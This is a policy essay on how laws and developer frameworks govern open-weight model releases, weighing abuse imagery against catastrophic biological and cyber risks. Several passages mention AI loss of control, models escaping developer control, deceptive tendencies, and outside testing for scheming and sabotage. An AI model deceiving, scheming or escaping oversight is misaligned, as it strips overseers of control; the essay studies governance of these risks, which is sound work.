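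The agency had been asked about large models, but its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, discussed NCII and CSAM at some length and noted that they come from models far below that size. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has about one billion parameters. Some of the report's best evidence of actual harm concerned these smaller models.

The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights then, and recommended that the government build its ability to monitor the risks and act later if necessary. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the report is now mainly of historical interest. But its difficulty with model size remains, because later American laws on frontier models set thresholds even further above the image generators.

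### American laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and, before releasing a new model, a summary of their assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty for each violation is up to $1 million.

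SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

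A million intimate images would not meet this definition, however much suffering they caused. Each image has its own victim, so the word "single" is almost enough to exclude them, and none involves the listed conduct.

The definition also accounts for marginal risk by excluding information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website to excuse its model, but not to a rival's model. California has in effect chosen a pre-AI baseline for information, so the definition still covers risk that builds up in small steps from one model to the next.

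SB 53 leaves the decision to release a model to its developer. The law gives outsiders better information and penalizes lying, but a company that describes its tests honestly and follows its own framework can still publish the weights of a model that many experts consider too dangerous to release.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

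Both state laws may face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. He told them not to propose overriding child-safety laws. A state may therefore find it politically easier to act against abusive images of children than to require that AI models be tested for biological weapons risks.

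An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

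Access before release is especially useful for open weights, because the government can't affect every copy after they are released. But the 30-day access period is shorter than the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, which was inconclusive. Officials can use the time to repeat a developer's tests and try to break its safeguards, but they can't learn much about how real people would use the model. Developers also can't prepare for the criteria as long as they are secret.

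### Britain's offences for abuse tools

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, even if the offender never produces an image. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

This offence avoids several of the EU ban's difficulties. It covers electronic files, so an add-on trained on abuse material can be illegal even without an interface or a business behind it. It also applies to someone who keeps the file at home for personal use. However, it covers only tools that somebody made or adapted to produce CSAM, so it excludes a general image model that can produce CSAM but was not designed to, even if the developer failed to filter the training data.

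The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Once the police learn that such an image exists, they can therefore act against a person who never shares it, which the Take It Down Act does not allow.

Only the systemic-risk duties, the two state laws on frontier models and the federal framework are designed to make anyone examine a model's dangers before release. The laws on images mostly regulate a finished product or a person's behaviour.

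| Law | Trigger | Regulated party | Timing | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk duties | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Model developers | Before and after release; enforceable since August 2026 | Large-scale risks, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
| EU ban in Article 5 | Output, plus intended purpose or inadequate safeguards | Providers and professional users of AI systems | From the first offer in the EU; since 2 December 2026 | NCII and CSAM |
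| Take It Down Act | Publishing an image, or a victim's request | People who publish; platforms | After publication; platform duty since May 2026 | Real and AI-made NCII |
| Minnesota's nudification law | Output | Operators of nudification services | Before anyone shares an image; under challenge by xAI | AI-made nude images of identifiable people |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | Before release and after incidents; since January 2026 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
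| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Before release and after incidents; from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |
| US federal access framework | Capability | Developers of the most capable models, voluntarily | Up to 30 days before release | Dangers from the most capable models |
| UK offence for CSAM tools | A tool made or adapted to produce CSAM | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies it | Before any image exists | CSAM |

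## How developers' release frameworks treat the two kinds of harm

Most of these laws let developers decide whether to release a model. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, but each company writes its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The frameworks share the idea of a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and needs new safeguards.

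Developers also deal with harms through usage policies, which restrict what customers may do, filters, which block some requests on hosted services, and model cards, which describe a model's training, tests and limits. These measures don't normally hold up a release. Under the major developers' current documents, risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control can hold one up, while developers mostly leave intimate images to usage policies and filters.

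### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and wrote its December 2026 policy with this in mind. The 12-page document covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (large-scale persuasion and deception), and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, as the Beijing News explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026).

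In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in a given release channel reduce the risk enough. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to. The lack of that tendency is reassuring in a hosted model but much less reassuring once the weights are public, because anyone can retrain the model and change its tendencies.

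The safeguards also differ between channels, so DeepSeek decides on hosted service and open weights separately. For open weights, it puts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models available through an API.

| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
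| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without service-layer guardrails, and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek assigns the tier separately in each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore reach L3 for cyberattacks. This is a sensible rule, since a model that is bad at chemistry can still help an attacker break into a network.

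At L2, DeepSeek must favor safeguards that keep working after release and consider releasing the model in phases. Data filtering would meet that preference better than a filter on the company's own servers. Every model it plans to publish must also go through the four sets of tests without the service-layer guardrails.

A red line is a level of danger DeepSeek will not accept. At L3, the analysis has to find a safety margin between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards, and staff have to record it internally. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). But the policy sets no minimum size for the margin. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers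 and does not promise to publish the full analysis. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the margin is.

The DeepSeek committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. The company's evaluators are independent of the staff who manage releases, so they should be under less pressure to pass a model. But the committee makes the final decision, and it includes people who build and sell the product. Liu doubts that AI companies will keep to their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

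Because of the reference models, the upper limit of L1 rises whenever any company publishes a stronger open model, which is a new form of the moving-baseline problem. The technology outlet Zhidx (智东西) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) that DeepSeek's risk estimates have to record each model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which partly addresses the problem. However, the tiers depend only on the comparison with current models, so it isn't clear what a worrying cumulative figure would change.

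### An image generator under DeepSeek's policy

Non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material are not among DeepSeek's four risk areas, and the detailed press accounts of the policy mention neither. A campaign of fake sexual images against a politician might count as harmful manipulation, but a schoolboy's fake nude of one classmate would not.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published Janus-Pro, an open-weight model that can generate images. If the company later built an image generator that could convincingly undress anyone in a photograph but was useless for hacking or biology, that model would probably be L1 in all four areas. It would still have to pass the applicable safety assessment, where DeepSeek's staff might notice the problem. But the policy's tiers would not require the ethics committee to approve the release, however many people the model was likely to harm.

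Some of DeepSeek's general measures could still help. It cleans and filters its training data, and it publishes a model card with each release. The card has to include the model's intended uses and known limits, the risk areas the company evaluated, and the reasons for the release. Zhidx also mentions licence and acceptable-use terms, but these cover the same four risk areas. DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, whose standard text doesn't restrict how people use the software. Of these measures, only data filtering would make the downloaded image generator harder to abuse.

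### Thinking Machines and its Inkling models

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, considered a wider range of harms when deciding whether to publish the weights of its language models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the decision and proposes two questions for future releases: whether the model is safe, and whether the world around it is ready.

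The company tested the Inkling models in three ways. Its own staff ran evaluations on weapons and cyberattacks, on a broad set of other misuse, and on harmful requests paired with harmless ones that looked similar. The paired requests were in 17 languages and included text, images and audio. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
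- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models.

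Handshake AI's work shows that a developer can include an everyday harm in the same pre-release assessment as biological weapons. The test concerned how a language model treats a vulnerable person, so it differs from the kind an image generator needs. Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle several kinds of media, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use. That question is well worth asking about an image model, since the abuse of Stable Diffusion grew as the tools became simpler.

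Thinking Machines' question about readiness works best for cyberattacks, because defenders who get a model early can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have the same tool. The company therefore suggests widening access in stages, first to defenders, then to vetted people who can fine-tune the model on the company's servers and to researchers who can study its inner workings. Monitored public access would come before open weights. The developer would move to the next stage only when the evidence supported it, and might never release the weights.

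Readiness is harder to define for intimate images. Platforms could remove pictures faster and app stores could refuse nudify apps, but the people in the photographs have no equivalent of a software patch to protect them. A society could be well prepared for a new model's cyber abilities but not for the images it can produce, so a single judgement of readiness would not be enough.

The company also hopes to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, for example by filtering training data. It relies on other groups' work, including *Deep Ignorance*, and reports no experiments of its own on this. It acknowledges that a model that reasons well might work out what the developer had filtered out. Even if the method works for virology, it would suit adult nudity much less, because consensual and abusive uses need nearly the same ability.

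Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what would stop a release, but it plans to publish a more detailed framework. For now, its approach covers more kinds of harm than DeepSeek's but is less specific about how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

### The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The largest American developers divide the subject much as DeepSeek does.

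| Developer | Risk areas in the framework | Threshold for action | Main rules on sexual imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" or "Critical" capability | Usage policies and the Model Spec |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated AI research | A separate threshold for each area | Usage Policy |
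| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Critical Capability Levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy |
| Meta | Chemical and biological attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control | Substantial contribution to a catastrophic scenario | Usage policies for its models; Community Standards on its platforms |

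OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's thresholds are far lower, at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law but would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says it handles many lesser harms elsewhere, and that it set its threshold high so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude".

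In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI gives five criteria for the capabilities it tracks: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. AI-made intimate images are a plausible risk, and researchers can count some of them. The harm is hard to undo once others have saved an image. But it doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe, and the company could argue that it isn't new because older tools could already cause it.

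A company can reclassify a harm, as OpenAI did with persuasion. OpenAI now handles persuasion outside its release framework, through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Evidence that a new model was unusually persuasive would therefore no longer trigger the framework's conditions for release, although OpenAI could still restrict how people used the model.

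Tracked risks can get a much quicker response. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified its response to a Critical capability. A threshold is much less useful if a company has to work out its response when a model may already have crossed it.

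Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similarly narrow scope. If a model reaches none of its capability levels, Google considers the model's risk acceptable for deployment under the framework. A model that is very good at turning photos of people into fake nudes could therefore pass, although Google says its other safety practices deal with other risks and may be stricter.

Google's framework has unusual provisions for open weights. A model that reaches a critical level normally needs strong protection against theft of its weights, which would make no sense if Google then published them. Google can still find the risk acceptable if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. It can also consider whether other public models are equally capable and poorly protected. These provisions don't make open release automatic, but they leave Google a lot of discretion.

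In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels for significant risks below its critical thresholds. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment. The framework therefore includes less extreme harms, but only in areas that could also produce extreme ones.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* made its threshold stricter that same month. In the earlier version, the threshold was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which hardly any model would do if a rival had the same ability. The threshold is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one, so two equally dangerous models could both meet it.

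Meta also requires a company-wide risk review for every new launch, separate from its catastrophic-risk framework. That review could in principle stop an image tool because it would enable abuse. For each frontier release, Meta promises to publish a preparedness report with the test results and the reasons for its decision on each catastrophic risk. It also promises to update the report if a closed model becomes open. The framework includes no such promise for the company-wide review, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether that review ever delays a launch.

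### Anthropic's biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic sets one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections when a model reaches either threshold, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who gets access, and security against theft.

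In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons but still released it as a hosted service. Like most of these thresholds, this one affected the conditions of release. An open-weight release could not meet those conditions.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His doubt is reasonable, because nobody can check the result against a real attack. The company has to rely on tests, small trials and expert opinion, but a threshold at least means it must decide before release.

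Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May to more closely match the danger it was worried about, so its judgements before and after that date are not directly comparable. The company published five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4. Frequent revision lets a company respond to new evidence, but it also lets it change a rule shortly before the rule would become inconvenient.

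None of the four frameworks sets a similar threshold for images, though one would be easier to check. A developer could set a maximum success rate for attempts to undress consenting adults in photographs, then compare its test results with what users did in the first weeks after release.

### The commitments made with Thorn

Developers have made separate promises about child safety. In April 2024, ten companies agreed to principles that two non-profit organisations, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, had drawn up. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Stability AI and the model-sharing site Civitai. They promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, to test their models for child-safety risks, and to release models only after training and evaluating them for child safety. They also agreed to publish progress reports.

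The promise about release is closer to a real condition for releasing a model than anything the frontier frameworks contain on sexual imagery. But the principles don't specify what result a model must achieve to pass, so a company can evaluate a model, find a serious weakness and still release it without clearly breaking the promise. The promise is also harder to keep because US law bars developers from testing a model by trying to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with it.

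The evidence on compliance is patchy. The two families of video models that dominated the sexual forums in Kamachee and colleagues' study came from Alibaba and Stability AI. Alibaba was not among the ten companies that made the commitment, and Stability AI released Stable Video Diffusion in November 2023, before it committed. The dominance of these models therefore shows how much a voluntary agreement can miss, even though it isn't evidence that a company broke its promise. xAI was not among the ten either.

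Civitai is a more direct test. Two years after it signed, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for coded terms and still found a large number of suspicious models. Their total includes models on Hugging Face, which was not among the original ten signatories, but it still suggests that Civitai had not solved the problem.

Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, made tests for sexual abuse part of its decision to release the weights of FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model, in 2025. According to the model card, the company filtered sexual content from the training data, worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images, and trained the model further to resist abusive requests. Outside testers then tried to obtain CSAM and NCII with written requests and uploaded pictures. They found the model more resistant than similar open models,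 and the company approved the release based on these results.

This is much better than what most video developers have reported. But the tests in the model card used requests and pictures, while a determined offender can change the model itself. The CSAM add-ons in Suriyakumar and colleagues' study included 74 for FLUX.1-dev, an earlier open model from the same company. A test that leaves the weights unchanged can't show how well a model resists such an add-on. Being more resistant than similar models is also an easy standard to meet if those models have hardly any protection.

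### The case for separate reviews

OpenAI's argument for concentrating on the worst risks is somewhat persuasive. A committee that dealt with every kind of misuse would hear constantly about images and fraud but never about a successful biological attack, so it could easily spend most of its time on the everyday complaints. Testing a model for help with viruses also requires biologists, who have little to contribute to a decision about nudity filters.

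Separate rules can also suit everyday harms better. When people find a new form of abuse, a company can change a usage policy or filter in a day without reconsidering whether it should have released the model. OpenAI's protections for DALL-E 2 apparently prevented large-scale abuse without a catastrophic-risk committee.

A framework limited to severe risks works only if somebody has the staff and authority to deal with other harms. xAI was on METR's list of companies with a frontier safety policy, but it launched an image editor that people immediately used to undress strangers in photos. Grok's safety team was reportedly tiny. Having a framework for severe risks did not mean that xAI had a second team handling other harms.

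Commercial pressure makes the difference in authority more important. According to Liu, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Such delays are expensive, and an employee who wants two more weeks to fix a nudity filter has a much weaker case if no company rule allows a bad result to delay the launch.

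Whether the risk of sexual abuse can delay a release matters more when a company publishes a model's weights than when it hosts the model. A company that hosts its model can release it with a poor filter and improve the filter later, although people will be harmed in the meantime, as they were by Grok. A company that publishes the weights can't fix the filter after release, so if the risk of sexual abuse could not delay the release, the company has lost its best opportunity to address it.

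It therefore seems reasonable to separate expertise and testing for the two kinds of harm, but not authority over open releases. Biologists can review biological risks while another team tests an image model, and each team can have the power to delay the release. Black Forest Labs' example suggests this is practical, at least for a company that specialises in images. Larger companies may already do something similar in reviews they don't publish. If so, they could make their claims easier to check by publishing test results and recording when a poor result delayed a launch, as Meta already promises to explain its decisions on catastrophic risks.

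## Four candidate policies tested on concrete cases

If separate teams can test for different harms while sharing the power to delay a release, that arrangement should produce better decisions than the alternatives. Four candidate policies cover most of what legislators and researchers have proposed:

- A threshold policy forbids anyone to publish a model's weights above a set level of training compute or dangerous capability.
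- A universal-safeguards policy requires a developer to show adequate safeguards against every harm on a list before it releases any model in any form.
- A downstream policy lets developers release what they like and puts the legal duties on hosts, apps, platforms and users.
- A shared-review policy sends every release through one procedure, with a separate test for each relevant harm and each release channel.

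The four test cases are simplified, but each resembles something developers have built or soon could:

- The small image model has about a billion parameters and open weights, and runs on a laptop. Its developer trained it on unfiltered images from the web, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 1.x.
- The language model also has open weights and is about as capable as the leading closed models. It produces only text, and its developer can't rule out that it would substantially help a novice make a pathogen.
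- The hosted editor alters photographs for users of a social network, as Grok did. Its weights are private.
- The combined model has open weights, the language model's knowledge of biology, and the ability to edit photographs realistically.

| Policy | Small image model | Language model | Hosted editor | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Allows it | Blocks the weights if tests put it over the line | Does not apply | Blocks the weights, but only because of biology |
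| Universal safeguards | Blocks it until its safeguards are adequate, which may be never | Blocks it until its safeguards are adequate | Blocks the launch until filters work | Blocks it until both sets of safeguards are adequate |
| Downstream | Allows it; acts against apps and shared images | Allows it; relies mainly on DNA sellers | Allows it; makes the network remove images | Allows it; relies on all of these |
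| Shared review | Delays the weights until the image test is satisfactory | Delays the weights until the biology test is satisfactory | Tests the filters before launch | Requires both tests, and either can delay the weights |

### Withholding weights above a threshold

A compute threshold would not cover the small image model, since training Stable Diffusion 1.x took at most a sixtieth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It also does nothing about the hosted editor, whose weights are already private. Someone who cared only about intimate images would have no reason to choose this policy.

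This policy works better for the language model, but the threshold is hard to set. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that other leading open models did about as well. On a test with 500 questions, chance moves a score by roughly two points. If the law had forbidden open weights for any model that matched the closed frontier, chance could have determined whether OpenAI was allowed to publish the weights.

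Compute is easier to measure than capability but a worse guide to danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would use compute only to set a minimum level of control for models trained with a lot of it. A model trained with little compute would not automatically count as safe, because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount.

The value of withholding a model also depends on whom it delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models three groups: sophisticated attackers, who may steal a model or use a foreign one; defenders; and opportunistic offenders, who use whatever is easy to get. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, publishing the weights now raises its expected capability *t* years later by

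Δ*C* = *q*e^(−λ*t*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, the attackers would have a 61 per cent chance of already having a substitute, so publishing would add only 39 per cent of the model's full value to them. It would add 50 per cent for defenders, and nearly 100 per cent for opportunistic offenders with no other source.

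On these assumptions, withholding a model hinders casual offenders most, although legislators usually write thresholds with serious attackers in mind. But in practice, people who want to make fake nudes can already use old image models and nudify apps, so a threshold would delay them only if the new model were much better or easier to use.

Commey also compared four release policies, from hosted access to minimally restricted weights, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best under some of them. Hosted access was best in 2.5 per cent of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest quarter. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. But the comparison does show why a capability score alone isn't enough to choose a policy, because two equally capable models may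 deserve different treatment if attackers can easily replace only one of them.

A threshold gives the right result for the combined model, but for an incomplete reason. If the developer brought the model below the threshold by removing the dangerous biology, it could publish the weights with the photo editor unchanged.

This policy would deny a blocked model's weights to users who need them, such as a hospital that can't send patient data to another company, even if nobody would have misused the model.

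### Requiring safeguards before every release

A universal-safeguards policy works best on the hosted editor. It would have required xAI to show before launch that its editor refused to undress strangers in images. A few employees could have checked this in a day. The policy also covers small models that a compute threshold misses.

An Arkansas law from April 2025 uses a similar standard. Kamachee and colleagues explain that it lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes, if the company lacked "reasonable safeguards". Unlike the EU's ban, it expressly names developers. But it applies only after someone has made the images, while the policy considered here would apply before release.

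The difficulty is deciding what counts as an adequate safeguard. Requiring it to survive determined retraining is too harsh for the image model, because no open image model can pass that test at present, and artists and designers would lose all of them. A rule that the developer only has to use the best methods available may be too weak for the language model. It could pass once its developer had filtered the training data, even though someone with the right documents might restore the missing knowledge.

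Testing for a long list of harms also produces more false alarms. If six tests each wrongly fail 5 per cent of safe models, and their errors are independent, about 26 per cent of safe models will fail at least one test. With two tests, just under 10 per cent will.

The number of models is another problem. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. One person spending a working day on each would take about 900 years to review them all. A government would have to exempt most models and would need a quick way to decide which.

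### Relying on downstream controls

A downstream policy burdens developers the least. In the case of the small image model, it can cut nudify apps off from customers and payments, but it can't stop people from using the model offline.

*Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* gives a reason to prefer this approach, warning that making open developers liable for downstream harm would effectively ban open models. The argument is convincing against unlimited liability, because a developer can't watch or stop what strangers do with a downloaded file and so can't limit what it might owe. It is much less convincing against duties a developer can complete before release, such as filtering the training data and testing a retrained copy.

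Downstream controls can also be too slow for the hosted editor. Kamachee and colleagues cite a researcher's count of 7,751 sexualised images from Grok in one hour in January 2026. American platforms have 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. If users had kept up that rate for 48 hours, they would have made about 372,000 more images before X had to remove the first one reported.

For the language model, this policy depends mostly on the companies that sell DNA and equipment. Someone who cared only about biological attacks would not want to rely on those companies alone. The combined model has the same weakness, no matter how well the controls on nudify apps work.

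### One review with a separate test for each harm

Under a shared review, the small image model would not need a biology test. Reviewers would retrain a copy on legal adult images and measure how much work it took to make the copy edit photos of consenting test subjects so that they appeared nude. A model with unfiltered training data would probably do very badly on this test, so the developer would have to filter the data and train the model again. This would cost money, and some users would dislike the result, as they did with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

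Reviewers would test the biology language model after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer could offer it as a hosted service in the meantime. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in a controlled setting. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

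The hosted editor would need a test of its filters and a short trial with enough users to reveal common misuse. The combined model would need both the image and biology tests, and a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on the other. If only the photo editor failed, the developer might be able to publish the language part and keep the editor on its own servers.

This is the only policy of the four that would give people worried about either kind of harm a good reason to choose it without setting an impossible standard for the other kind. But it can't address models that are already public or developers who ignore it, so any review of new releases would also need downstream controls.

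### Tiered release and who would run it

Özcan and colleagues' *Beyond the Binary* proposes a version of shared review in which developers must demonstrate safety before releasing a model more widely. Most models would remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it under rules like those of UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then go without them.

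As written, the proposal mainly addresses catastrophic risks. It calls for specialists in areas such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure, and mentions deepfakes only as a subject for public education. The small image model would probably stay in the open tier.

Two proposals from 2026 have a similar gap. One, by Tse and colleagues, sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted access, and a red zone where the developer suspends release. It would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because users can retrain it. But the framework covers only models near the frontier, to avoid burdening developers of less advanced models.

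Toh and Jain propose tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work, and would assign each system to the highest tier indicated by its capability, autonomy, field of use, or purpose and safety record. A small image generator could easily end up in the learning tier. They consider the stakes low and open weights appropriate in that tier, but Stable Diffusion is a strong counterexample.

A tiered system could close this gap by also asking whether each image or video model can, after modest retraining, make realistic sexual images of a real person. Any model that can would undergo an image test regardless of its size, but would not necessarily be banned.

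Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, because formal international standards take too long. They acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities, that Singapore's focuses more on particular applications, and that the American institute's future was uncertain when they wrote. Toh and Jain compare three arrangements. Developers could assign their own tiers, which is quick but unverified. Regulators could set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and imprecise. The third option, which they prefer, is for an independent body to certify each model.

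An independent body has another advantage in testing for CSAM, because a government could authorise one secure institution to do it without permitting every start-up to do the same. That institution would also need biologists, or a partner that employs them, for the biology test.

*Beyond the Binary* says that access controls require continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, but doesn't estimate the cost. Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may be harder for small developers and academics than for large companies. Suppose, for example, that every review costs $300,000. That would add 0.3 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training project. Training Stable Diffusion 1.x took about 150,000 chip-hours, or $300,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, so the same review would double the cost.

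Separate tests would reduce this burden, because most of the expense of a biology review has nothing to do with images. An image developer needs a short retraining run, photographs of consenting adults and a few reviewers, not an eight-week laboratory trial. A public body could supply the test and waive the fee for small developers. It should not exempt them from the test, because a small developer's image model can cause as much abuse as a large company's.

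### The case for one policy

One argument for a single policy is that both kinds of harm can follow from the same irreversible act, releasing a model's weights. Casper, who works mainly on making safeguards harder to remove, discusses intimate deepfakes and biological misuse as parts of one problem with open weights. He thinks these deepfakes are becoming one of the first areas where AI has had widespread and devastating effects.

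One objection is that the same act can carry very different risks. A publisher can't recall a cookbook or a bomb-making manual once people have copies, but nobody would apply the same rules to both. Another is that Grok's images came from a hosted model, so this harm can also occur without published weights.

But the developer of the combined model has only one file to publish and one chance to decide. If one agency approved the model's image generation and another approved its biology capabilities, neither approval alone would be enough to release it. The premise therefore supports a single decision by people who have all the evidence, but it doesn't support using a single standard.

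Another argument for a single policy is that some safeguards, such as data filtering and tests on retrained copies, help with both harms. Casper also describes split deployment, in which a developer publishes some of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its own servers. Nobody could then run the complete model without the developer, which could filter requests about both viruses and photographs.

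Data filtering still needs a separate detector for each harm, though sharing the rest of the filtering system should save a developer money. Split deployment would take away private, offline use, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights. Casper says researchers still have to make split deployment secure and efficient.

One premise is that developers who fail to prevent a visible harm are more likely to fail to prevent a hidden one. The public could see how xAI handled Grok, but can't observe how well a company would prevent a biological attack. Suppose half of developers have weak safety processes and half have strong ones. Those with weak processes fail to prevent harmful images 80 per cent of the time and overlook a dangerous biological capability 50 per cent of the time. For those with strong processes, the rates are 20 per cent and 10 per cent.

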